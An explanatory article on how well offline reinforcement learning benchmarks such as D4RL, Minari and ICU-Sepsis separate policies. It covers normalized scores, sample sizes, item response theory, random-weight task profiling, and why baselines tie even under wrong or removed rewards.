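# How well benchmark environments separate offline reinforcement learning policies

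## What is compared when an offline reinforcement learning policy is tested?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and faces a new situation. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its choices to increase its total reward. In the usual, online form, the program collects this experience itself by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the program must learn a rule for acting from a fixed dataset of decisions that someone or something else made, without interacting with the environment.

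Offline reinforcement learning is appealing in fields where experiments are expensive or harmful. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained program treat patients and would not allow a half-trained one to do so, but hospitals already have the treatment histories of past patients, which a program can learn from.

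A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers compare policies on benchmarks, which are shared test problems and data. The conclusions they can draw depend on which parts of the test are fixed and which vary.

### A decision problem and a record of it

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built a small one from the hospital records of about 17,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its parts are these:

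- **States.** Every four hours the patient is in one of 716 states, most of them clusters of similar medical measurements. Three of the 716 only mark the end of an episode.
- **Actions.** The clinician picks one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.
- **Transitions.** For each state and action, a table gives the probability of every possible next state. Only the present state and action matter, not the history before them; this is the "Markov" part.
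- **Reward.** Survival brings a reward of 1. Everything else brings 0.
- **Discount factor.** A number γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later. Choudhary and colleagues set it to 1, so that a slow recovery counts as much as a quick one. At 0.99, the value in earlier work on sepsis, a recovery after three days (18 steps) would count for about 0.83.

The quantity to maximize is the expected return of a policy π, the average over many episodes of the discounted sum of rewards:

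J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

In the sepsis problem this is simply the probability that a patient survives. A policy that picks doses at random reaches 0.78 and the best possible policy 0.88. (These are facts about the simulator. Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion from it for medical practice.)

An offline dataset for such a problem is a list of recorded steps, each with a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The behavior policy is whoever or whatever chose the actions. In the hospital records, that means the clinicians. In other datasets, it may be a trained program, a script, a person with a joystick or a mixture, and this information is often unavailable to the learner.

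A dataset's support is the set of states and actions it covers, and most of the difficulty of offline RL lies at the edge of that support. If clinicians never gave the highest dose of vasopressor in some state, the record contains no evidence about that dose in that state. A learner cannot ignore such gaps, because a policy must sometimes act differently from the clinicians to improve on them. Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions from data that record only what happened.

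The trouble takes a specific form in methods that learn values. These methods estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s, by pulling the estimate for each recorded step toward

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the action that the new policy would take there. If a′ lies outside the support, no recorded outcome has ever corrected Q(s′, a′), and its value is a guess that a neural network extrapolates from other cases. Some of these guesses will be too high, and a policy that picks the action with the highest value will pick exactly those. An online learner would try the action, get a poor result and revise the estimate. Offline, the error stays, enters the estimate for the preceding state through the same formula, and can grow with each round of training.

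Unfamiliar states are also a danger, even for a policy that only imitates. After one wrong action, it may reach a state missing from the data, where further mistakes are more likely. Levine and colleagues give a worst-case bound for an imitator whose training data contain the optimal action at every step. If its error rate on familiar states is ε and an episode lasts H steps, the best bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε, so doubling the episode length quadruples the bound. If the imitator could visit new states and learn the right action in each, the bound would grow only with Hε.

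### Three families of methods

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) divides the field into much finer categories, but three families are enough to understand most benchmark tables.

Behavior cloning (BC) trains a policy to predict the action recorded in the dataset for each state. It ignores reward, so it should perform roughly as well as the behavior policy. A common variant imitates only the best episodes, for instance the top tenth by return.

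Pessimistic value-based methods learn Q as above but keep value estimates low for actions that the data cover poorly, so that the policy stays within the data's support. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is the standard example. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under mild conditions, CQL's estimates are a lower bound on the policy's true value. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) has a similar effect because it considers only actions close to those in the dataset.

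Return-conditioned sequence models, of which Decision Transformer is the best known, treat an episode as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. They learn to predict each action from what came before it and the return earned over the rest of the episode. At test time, the user specifies a high return and the model produces actions that tended to accompany high returns in the data.

### Running the policy, or estimating from the record

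In offline reinforcement learning, usually only the training is offline. In most benchmarks, the researcher runs the trained policy in a simulator for a number of episodes and averages the returns. The alternative is off-policy evaluation (OPE), which estimates the policy's return from data recorded under another policy, for example by giving more weight to episodes in which the new policy would probably have acted the same way. A hospital without a trustworthy simulator can only use OPE or test the policy on patients.

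Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) chose to test policies in simulators for *D4RL*, the most widely used suite, because they judged off-policy evaluation (OPE) "not yet reliable enough" and because tests on real systems are hard to standardize. The scores therefore measure how a policy performs in the simulator, which may differ from how it would perform in a hospital ward or on a road. Researchers may also be tempted to use the simulator to choose an algorithm's settings, which nobody could do in a truly offline application. Fu and colleagues therefore set aside some tasks for tuning and reserved others for the final scores.

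### What a benchmark holds fixed

A benchmark score depends on four things besides the policy, and a change in any of them can change the result.

The environment is the software that implements the MDP. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minari* that a different time limit, a newer version of the physics simulator or a missing wrapper (a layer of code that alters what the policy sees or does) makes scores incomparable. They add that the mismatch can't be detected from the recorded data.

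The dataset is separate from the environment, since one simulator can serve many datasets. The D4RL benchmark has several datasets for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Fu and colleagues found that behavior cloning, tested on the same robot with the same physics, scored 29.0 when it learned from the records of a half-trained policy and 111.9 when the dataset also held an equal amount of expert data.

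The scoring rule turns an episode into a score, which may be the summed reward, whether the policy reached a goal, or separate figures for reward and safety. Two policies that reach the same goal at different speeds have the same success rate but different discounted returns.

The remaining part of the comparison is the evaluation procedure, which sets the number of episodes, the number of training runs, and which checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) counts. The choice of checkpoint matters because some algorithms get worse late in training. Younis and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run and acknowledge that this is optimistic. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) scores the final checkpoint over 100 episodes. The same training run could get quite different scores under these two procedures.

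### The normalized score

Returns come in arbitrary units. An expert hopper in D4RL earns about 3,234 and an expert half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, 12,135, which makes an average over the raw numbers meaningless. Fu and colleagues rescale each return between two reference points:

normalized score = 100 × (policy's return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that acts at random scores 0, and the reference expert scores 100. Some authors leave out the factor of 100, so the expert scores 1.

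On the half-trained hopper data, BCQ's average return was 1752.4 and the expert's was 3234.3. The published figures imply a random return of about −20, so BCQ's score is 100 × 1772.4 / 3254.3, or 54.5. The formula can also be used to check published tables. Fu and colleagues list CQL on the same task with a score of 58.0 and a raw return of 2557.3, but the formula converts that return to 79.2. Their CQL score for another robot, the walker, is 79.2, but its raw return converts to 58.0, so the two entries seem to have been swapped in one of the tables.

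Normalized scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100, because a policy can do worse than chance or better than the reference expert. The size of a gap between two scores also doesn't show how much the gap matters. In the sepsis simulator, with the best policy as the expert, the scale from 0 to 100 covers ten percentage points of survival, and a policy that saves 83 of 100 patients would score 50.

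The reference expert also differs from suite to suite. Younis and colleagues trained new experts for their own locomotion datasets, and their walker expert earns 1.49 times the return of D4RL's. A policy that matched D4RL's expert would score only about 67 against the new one. Omi and colleagues use the dataset's average return as the expert level, so a policy earns full marks by doing as well as the data it learned from, even if a mediocre policy produced that data. Two scores are comparable only if they use the same reference returns.

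### The main suites

Five suites recur in what follows.

- **D4RL** (2020) pairs datasets with simulators for robot locomotion, mazes, a robotic hand, a kitchen, traffic and driving. Younis and colleagues still call it the default benchmark in late 2026.
- **Minari** is its maintained successor, a library of 338 datasets that includes a regenerated D4RL. The new data are not identical to the old, because the simulators have changed.
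- **OGBench**, by Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, has 85 datasets on which a policy must reach goals that the tester sets, and scores it by its success rate over five of them. It also has 410 single-task versions with ordinary rewards, on which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) bases its experiments.
- **DSRL** adds safety: Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a cost for unsafe events beside the reward in 38 tasks of robot control and driving.
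- **ICU-Sepsis** is the clinical simulator described above. It comes as tables of probabilities and not as patient records, so an offline test on it needs a dataset recorded in the simulator.

### Two policies, or two algorithms

Benchmark papers mostly rank algorithms, while a person about to deploy something has to choose a policy. The difference affects what counts as evidence.

A policy is a single trained rule that does not change after training ends. Its score varies only because episodes differ in their starting states and random transitions. Running two policies for more episodes is therefore enough to compare them more precisely.

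An algorithm produces a different policy each time it is run. Part of the variation comes from the seed, the number that determines the network's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Part comes from settings that the researcher picks, such as the learning rate, the size of the network or the degree of pessimism. Running more test episodes only measures the same policy more precisely, so measuring this variation requires training again with other seeds and settings. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms and found that scores varied more across settings than across seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset.

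A result in the tables of Younis and colleagues illustrates the gap. On expert data for the walker, a value-based algorithm called AWAC averaged 29.4 over three seeds, while plain behavior cloning averaged 101.9. AWAC's average could come from three policies that all stumble, or from one that walks fairly well and two that fall immediately. The two cases are about equally bad for somebody choosing an algorithm, since most runs fail in both. But in the second case, somebody choosing a policy could keep the one that walks, if a test could identify it.

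## How can a test's power to separate policies be measured?

Two things decide whether a test can identify the better of two policies: the gap between their average scores, and how much each policy's score varies from one episode to the next. Suppose policies A and B each run for n episodes, with average scores m_A and m_B and standard deviations s_A and s_B. The gap relative to the noise is

d = (m_A − m_B) / √((s_A² + s_B²) / n)

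The denominator is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one. If d is above 1.96 or below −1.96, two equal policies would show a gap this large by chance less than 5% of the time. By the usual convention, the test has then separated the pair, and any smaller gap counts as a tie.

In the sepsis simulator, random dosing saves 78% of patients and the best possible policy saves 88%. Testing each policy on 100 simulated patients gives a standard error of 5.3 percentage points for the difference. A measured gap of 10 points then gives d = 1.9 (the gap divided by its standard error), so the best possible policy would tie with random dosing. With 1,000 patients per policy, the same gap would give d = 6.0.

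A natural measure of a test's power to separate a set of policies is the share of pairs it separates. Stekel (2026), in *MTEB-BR*, reports this figure for a benchmark of text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search. Stekel counted a pair of models as separated if one kept its lead in over 95% of random resamplings of the benchmark's 22 tasks. The benchmark separated 78.7% of the 4,278 pairs among 93 models, but only about 3% of the pairs adjacent in the ranking.

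The share of pairs that a test separates depends heavily on which policies are compared. Adding a random policy and a broken algorithm to an offline RL table would raise the share without helping anyone choose between the top two policies. The share also depends on how strict the test is. Among 13 equally good policies there are 78 pairs, and a test at the 5% level would separate about four of them by chance. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 language models on programming tasks inside a game engine. It separated 34 of the 78 pairs, but only 15 after correcting for the number of comparisons.

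### How many episodes a comparison needs

When each episode ends in success or failure, a standard formula gives the number of episodes to plan for. With true success rates p₁ and p₂, each policy needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 from asking for 80% power, meaning the test should detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

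| Success rates | Gap | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.30 | about 40 |
| 0.78 and 0.88 | 0.10 | about 220 |
| 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.10 | about 350 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.05 | about 430 |

Near the top of the scale two effects pull against each other. Episodes of a policy that nearly always succeeds vary little, which is why 0.78 and 0.88 need fewer episodes than 0.60 and 0.70. But good policies also have little room to differ, and halving the gap quadruples the number of episodes if the noise stays the same. With 100 episodes each, the number that Omi and colleagues used per policy, a test would detect the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 only about 27% of the time. (For returns instead of successes, the two variances of the returns replace the terms in square brackets.)

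Samples are often much smaller on physical robots because every trial takes a person's time. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, also uses a small sample of 10 episodes per task, which leaves a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. It advises at least 100 episodes for comparing policies on a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites an example with 20 trials per policy and an 18-point gap, in which the lower-scoring policy still has a more than 10% chance of being the better one. Even after 20 successes in 20 trials, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is 83.2%, according to *Physical AI* (2026).

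One of two ways to reduce the number of trials needed is to start both policies from the same conditions, so that an unusually hard start counts against both. The comparison then depends on how often exactly one of the two succeeds. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives a requirement of 57 matched pairs for a 20-point difference, whereas the formula above gives about 95 independent episodes per policy at success rates of 0.4 and 0.6. In a simulator, matching usually requires only reusing the episodes' random seeds.

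The other way is to stop early, but checking an ordinary test after every trial and stopping at the first significant result would produce far too many false positives. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced STEP, a sequential test that allows repeated checks, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extended the approach to scores finer than success or failure. *Physical AI* reports that a sequential test of this kind reduced the number of trials by up to 32%.

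Simulated episodes take so little compute that running 430 of them is rarely a problem. With enough episodes, a test will separate any two fixed policies whose true averages differ at all, even if the difference is too small to matter. A benchmark table should therefore report the size of the gap and its margin of error, as well as whether the test separated the policies.

### Fine and coarse discrimination

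Running more episodes can't separate two policies if the true gap between them is zero, and some environments force it to be zero. Insa Cabrera (2010) met this problem while building a program that generates random environments as intelligence tests for people, animals and machines (*Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes*, a Spanish degree thesis). An environment that always returns the same reward gives every agent the same score, and one that gives rewards at random, whatever the agent does, can't separate agents either.

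The remedy was a condition called reward sensitivity. A deterministic environment meets it if, after any sequence of actions, the agent still has two possible continuations of the same length, up to some limit n, that lead to different total rewards. The environment may include regions the agent can't leave, as long as its actions there still affect the reward. Draughts fails the condition because some positions are lost whatever the player does next. Insa Cabrera suggests fixing this by counting a loss in 45 moves as better than a loss in 25.

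Measuring reward sensitivity can rule out environments that cannot separate policies, but it does not guarantee that the remaining ones will. The states where the choice of action matters may be ones that none of the tested policies visits, or all of the policies may handle them equally well.

A small game from the thesis illustrates another problem. A robot faces three cells, each with a button under it. One cell holds a white ball, another holds a black ball, and the third is empty, in one of four equally likely arrangements. The robot earns 1 for pressing the button under the white ball, −1 for the one under the black ball, and 0 for the one under the empty cell.

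| Arrangement (left, middle, right) | Always press middle | Always press right |
|---|---|---|
| empty, white, black | 1 | −1 |
| empty, black, white | −1 | 1 |
| white, empty, black | 0 | −1 |
| white, black, empty | −1 | 0 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The two policies never earn the same reward, yet their average rewards are identical. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) distinguishes fine from coarse discriminating power. Fine discriminating power compares two agents in each situation and then averages the differences. Coarse discriminating power averages each agent's results and then compares the averages. In the paper, the situations are line-ups of other agents, but they can also be arrangements of balls. With the absolute difference as the measure, fine discrimination between the two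 policies is 1.5 and coarse discrimination is 0.

Published benchmarks show the same pattern. In *OpenGameEval*, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash differ by 0.1 percentage points in overall pass rate. Turkel and colleagues compared the two models on each of the 84 tasks and found significant differences on 17, eight in favor of one model and nine in favor of the other. Chance explains little of this, because the same test flagged only 0.6 tasks on average when they simulated pairs of identical models. Two policies with nearly equal averages can thus have quite different strengths, and someone who knows which situations will come up in use can choose between them.

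A test can also separate pairs of policies without putting the policies in order. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo give the example of three players who beat one another in a circle. That can't happen when each policy plays alone and receives one average score, but A may still tie with B, and B with C, while A clearly beats C. For this reason, Stekel reports about a dozen tiers of models instead of 93 ranks, and the number of tiers ranges from 8 to 15 depending on how strict the test is.

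### The item response model

*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) distinguishes a task's difficulty, which concerns how well a group does on it on average, from its discriminating power, which concerns how much results vary within the group. The share of separated pairs leaves out this distinction. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives each task a number for each property.

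In its two-parameter form, a policy of ability θ succeeds on a task with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A policy whose ability θ equals b succeeds half the time. The discrimination a determines how steeply the probability of success rises with ability around that point, where the slope is a/4.

For example, a task with a = 2 might be used to compare two policies with abilities 0.5 and −0.5. If b = 0, the policies succeed at rates of 0.73 and 0.27, and the sample-size formula gives about 15 episodes each. If b = −3, the rates are 0.999 and 0.993, and the formula gives roughly 1,800 episodes each. The policies nearly tie because the task is too easy, even though their abilities and a haven't changed. If b = 3, the rates are 0.007 and 0.001, and the policies nearly tie because the task is too hard.

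A task can also be a poor test even when its difficulty is right. With b = 0 but a = 0.5, the rates are 0.56 and 0.44, and telling the policies apart takes about 250 episodes per policy.

Hernández-Orallo also gives a version with a third parameter c, the success rate that guessing achieves:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A floor of *c* multiplies every gap by 1 − *c*. A floor of 0.78, as in the sepsis simulator, would shrink the gap between 0.73 and 0.27 from 46 points to 10. For scores on a continuous scale, such as returns, a straight line often replaces the curve, and its slope replaces the parameter *a*.

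Stekel fitted the two-parameter model to the 93 embedding models and 22 tasks. The six tasks that involve searching a collection of documents had the highest discriminations, from 1.49 to 2.05, while a fact-checking task had the lowest, 0.47. These values closely followed the spread of scores on each task (a rank correlation of 0.88), so for whole tasks the model added little information beyond the standard deviation. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that discrimination also varied between individual questions. In one test of hazardous biology knowledge, most questions discriminated weakly and a few very sharply.

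Turkel and colleagues fitted the model to 13 language models and 84 tasks, with 16 attempts at each task. Seven tasks were clearly more discriminating than the median. One required lights that turn on and off with the time of day, and models passed it on 14% of attempts. Another required fixing a reported error, and models passed it on 90% of attempts. Among tasks of moderate difficulty, discrimination had almost no relation to the pass rate, so aiming for a pass rate of 50% would not have produced a discriminating test. All seven tasks had a requirement that the prompt implied but did not state. The lights, for example, need a cycle of day and night to respond to.

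The model needs many test-takers, and 13 are few. Turkel and colleagues contrast their panel with earlier projects that used tens, hundreds or thousands of models, and they treat their own fit as a diagnostic. Two of its weaknesses are instructive for anyone who would try this on policies:

- **Tasks that nobody solves.** No model passed six of the tasks even once, so the data contain no information on how those tasks separate models. The fit nevertheless placed all six between 6th and 12th of 84 for discrimination. A large b explains universal failure whatever the value of a, so the estimate of a reflects the statistician's starting assumptions.
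- **Test-takers that resemble one another.** About 79% of the variation in ability lay between the four families of models and not between versions within a family. Thirteen models from four families carry less information than thirteen unrelated ones.

Offline RL could supply many test-takers, since every trained policy can count as one. Omi and colleagues' 162,864 policies would be enough in number, but they come from ten algorithms, and policies from the same algorithm may well resemble each other, as models from the same company do.

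A deeper limit is that item response theory typically assumes a single ability, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). In *OpenGameEval*, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first at writing scripts and eighth at changing scenes, while Claude Opus 4.8 ranked fifth at writing scripts and first at changing scenes. A single θ per model cannot reproduce that reversal. Policies that trade speed against safety would pose the same problem.

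### Profiling a task without training anything

Fitting an item response model requires a collection of trained policies. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, proposed a method that takes much less computation. It gives a small neural network random weights, uses it as the policy, records its score, and repeats this many times. Because the networks aren't trained, no choice of learning algorithm or tuning can bias the result.

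In one study, researchers used three neural network designs, the largest with two hidden layers of four units each. For each design, they drew 10,000 networks at random and ran each for 20 episodes on five classic control problems from the Gym library. They then sorted the networks by average score and examined the whole distribution, including how much each network's score varied between episodes. All five problems together took under 20 hours on one machine.

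The problems turned out to be very different:

- **CartPole** (balance a pole on a moving cart). Over 3% of random networks without any hidden layer reached the score that counts as solving the task. At that rate, a person guessing networks blindly would need about 33 tries on average. Oller and colleagues call the task trivial and doubt its value for testing sophisticated algorithms.
- **MountainCar** (rock a weak car back and forth until it climbs a hill). Most networks sat on a large plateau at the minimum score, which gives a method that improves step by step nothing to follow.
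- **MountainCarContinuous** (the same with finely adjustable force). No network without a hidden layer scored above 0. The best with two hidden layers reached 96.1, above the solving score of 90.
- **Pendulum** (swing a pendulum up and hold it there). The best of all the networks scored −635, far from the solving score of −140.
- **Acrobot** (swing up a two-part arm). The best networks came fairly close, with about −76 against a solving score of −60.

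Scores varied most between episodes for networks with middling performance. The worst networks failed every time and the best succeeded every time, while those in between needed favorable starting conditions to succeed. Comparisons of half-trained policies are therefore often the noisiest.

Random weight guessing is good at exposing tasks that are too easy, but less useful for measuring whether a task can separate good policies from each other. CartPole separates random networks well because their scores cover nearly the whole range, but any two competent policies will both score the maximum of 200. Oller and colleagues leave open how well their profiles predict the performance of learning algorithms.

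Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, turned the same procedure into a single number. Its building block is entropy, H, a measure of unpredictability: a certain outcome has 0 bits and a fair coin toss has 1. Policy information capacity (PIC) is

PIC = H(R) − average over policies of H(R | policy)

where R is the return of an episode. The first term is large if returns vary a lot overall. The second is large if returns vary even when the policy stays the same. PIC is therefore the part of the variation that comes from the choice of policy, and it is 0 when rewards are constant or purely random.

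If the two policies from the item response example are equally likely to be chosen, PIC is 0.16 bits on the task of suitable difficulty, where they succeed at rates of 0.73 and 0.27. On the task that is too easy, PIC is 0.002 bits.

Furuta and colleagues also proved a link to the problem of picking the better of two policies. If returns follow a normal distribution with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, their bound on the probability of getting the order wrong after N episodes each works out to

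exp(−N(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₁ + σ₂)²))

averaged over the pairs of policies one might draw. This is again the gap relative to the noise. When the gap is as large as each policy's standard deviation, 24 episodes each bring the bound down to 5%.

Experiments on 12 control tasks ran 56,000 random networks for 1,000 episodes each, then tested whether the results predicted the average normalized score of a range of learning algorithms. Policy information capacity (PIC) predicted this score poorly. Policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), a variant that measures information about whether an episode was near-optimal, did much better, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.37 for the variance of returns.

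That is evidence about how solvable a task is, not how well it separates policies. A task that every algorithm solves has a high average score but is useless for ranking them. Furuta and colleagues also stress that the result depends on the sampled policies, and random networks may behave nothing like the policies that training later produces. Their definition allows any distribution over policies. Computing PIC over trained policies would measure discriminative power much more directly, but would require training them first.

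### Comparing two rankings

Often the question is whether two tests agree, for example a short test and a long one, or a test and its own repetition with fresh episodes. Kendall's tau answers it by looking at every pair of policies:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose the true order of four policies is A, B, C, D and a test ranks them A, C, B, D. Only one of the six pairs, B and C, is in the wrong order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs agree.

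Stekel used τ to find out how far a test could be shortened by keeping only its most informative questions. On a set of 5,208 examples of toxic and harmless text, the 50 examples that the item response model rated most informative reproduced the full ranking of models with a τ of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for 50 random examples. When Stekel chose the examples using half of the models and ranked the other half, the figures were 0.82 and 0.55, which are a fairer estimate of how well the method would work on new models.

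Tau counts every swapped pair equally, regardless of the gap in scores or the pair's position in the ranking. If the true order is A, B, C, D, the rankings B, A, C, D and A, B, D, C both have a tau of 0.67. Someone who deploys the top-ranked policy would choose the best one only with the second ranking.

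## Why do baselines so often score the same?

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained five offline RL algorithms on the expert data for D4RL's walker. The average scores ran from 108.3 to 110.9, and plain behavior cloning scored 108.3. Results like this are common in the field, and they have several possible causes:

- **Ceiling.** Every competent policy nears the top score. When Li and colleagues had a simulated robot arm close a window, cloning succeeded every time and the five algorithms succeeded in 90% to 100% of episodes.
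- **Floor.** Every policy nears the bottom. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, had a robotic hand carry a ball to a target. Cloning and two versions of CQL all scored 0.0%.
- **Too few episodes or seeds.** The gap is smaller than its margin of error. On a task of turning a pen in the hand, Kumar and colleagues measured 73.0% for cloning and 74.1% for tuned CQL, with uncertainties of 9.1 and 6.1 points over three seeds.
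- **Data so good that imitation suffices.** Cloning matches the best algorithm because the behavior policy was already excellent. The walker scores above are an example. They are not at the ceiling of the task, since Minari's walker expert earns much more than D4RL's.
- **Data that steer any cautious learner to good behavior.** The algorithms score well even if someone replaces the reward with nonsense, so their scores say little about how well they use it.
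- **Policies that really are equally good.** The gap stays near zero however many episodes the test has, and harder versions of the task don't open it.

Baselines can also tie because a simulator's makers had to invent part of its dynamics. The two causes in the data are the hardest to see in a results table, because the scores look good and may be well above those of a random policy.

### Taking the reward away

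An algorithm that beats behavior cloning by using the reward should lose its lead when the reward is removed. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) ran this test in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They wanted to learn rewards from human preferences, so they needed tasks on which a better reward leads to a better policy.

They trained on 17 D4RL datasets, once with the true rewards, once with the dataset's average reward at every step, and once with zero at every step. They tried four algorithms, and their table gives the scores of one of them, Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR). AWR imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those followed by higher returns than usual. These are some of the raw returns, averaged over three seeds ("medium" data come from a half-trained policy and "random" data from a random one):

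| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Half-cheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Highway merging, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
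| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |

The last column compares the true-reward score with the three scores that need no knowledge of the reward, namely those for average reward, zero reward and the random policy:

drop = (true − best of the three) / (true − worst of the three)

A negative result counts as 0. For the small maze, the drop is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or 87.3%.

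The drop was below 5% on ten of the 17 datasets. Shin and colleagues set a cut-off of 20% and kept five datasets for their later experiments: both mazes, highway merging, the random half-cheetah data and one kitchen task. The mazes show most clearly why reward can matter, because their data record trips to randomly chosen places and only the reward identifies the goal. The cut-off is a matter of judgment. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), set it at 25%, which would have excluded the half-cheetah data, where the drop was 20.0%.

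A small drop in score is harder to interpret than a large one, because two versions of an algorithm can score about the same when both fail. In Shin and colleagues' table, AWR failed on the half-cheetah's expert data with either reward, earning 467.8 with the true reward and 511.1 with the average reward, while the expert earns about 12,135. The table is therefore weak support for their argument that expert data make the reward unnecessary because a trivial reward often yields expert performance.

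The choice of algorithm matters too. AWR scored 4096.0 on the medium half-cheetah data, or about 35 when normalized, whereas cloning scored 42.2 in Li and colleagues' experiments. In the same experiments, CQL scored 57.2 on that dataset with the true reward and 43.2 with zero reward. The reward was therefore useful on this dataset, but AWR made little use of it.

The hopper rows contain a clue to something else. AWR weights each recorded action by

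exp((R − V) / β)

where R is the return that followed the action, V is the return to expect from that state, and β sets how strongly the weights differ. If all rewards are zero, then R and V are zero, every weight is 1, and AWR becomes cloning. But a constant positive reward makes R grow with the number of steps left in the episode. Since a hopper's episode ends when it falls, AWR then favors actions that kept the hopper upright. The average reward beat the zero reward on all five hopper datasets. On the half-cheetah, whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, the difference went both ways. The length of the episodes had given away part of what the reward was supposed to teach.

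### Training on the wrong reward

Li and colleagues replaced the reward of each recorded step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. The negated reward penalizes a hopper for staying upright and moving forward.

Li and colleagues chose five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, CQL and Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) are popular in practice, and Decision Transformer is not explicitly pessimistic. The data were 15 D4RL datasets for three robots, 15 datasets for a robot arm, and 16 safety datasets. On the safety datasets, ordinary algorithms trained only on the safe steps often came close to specialized ones. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies, including tuning runs. Each reported D4RL score is an average over ten seeds with 50 episodes per seed.

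These are ATAC's normalized scores on some D4RL datasets. "Replay" datasets contain the experience a policy collected during training, and "medium-expert" datasets mix episodes from half-trained and expert policies.

| Dataset | Data average | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
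| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Hopper, replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium hopper data, all three wrong rewards produced better policies than the true one. These policies kept the hopper upright for almost the full 1,000 steps, compared with an average of 457 in the data. On the walker's medium data, the wrong rewards lowered scores by 10 to 14 points, but the policies still beat cloning. On the half-cheetah's medium data, the wrong rewards eliminated the advantage over cloning, and on its medium-expert data the policies scored far below cloning.

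The walker's episodes, like the hopper's, end with a fall, which is the relevant difference from the half-cheetah.

### How caution turns into good behavior

Li and colleagues explain the hopper's result as the joint effect of pessimism and the way the data were cut off. It works in four steps:

1. The recording stops when the robot falls. Bad episodes are therefore short, and good ones run to the time limit.
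2. A pessimistic algorithm assigns a very low value to whatever lies outside the data. The point where a bad episode breaks off is the edge of the support, so actions that lead there get a low value as well.
3. The low value spreads backward to earlier steps through the update formula for Q. The policy learns to avoid not only the last action before a fall but also the ones that made the fall likely.
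4. What remains is behavior that can continue within the data for a long time. If the only such behavior in the data is hopping forward, the policy hops forward, whatever the reward was.

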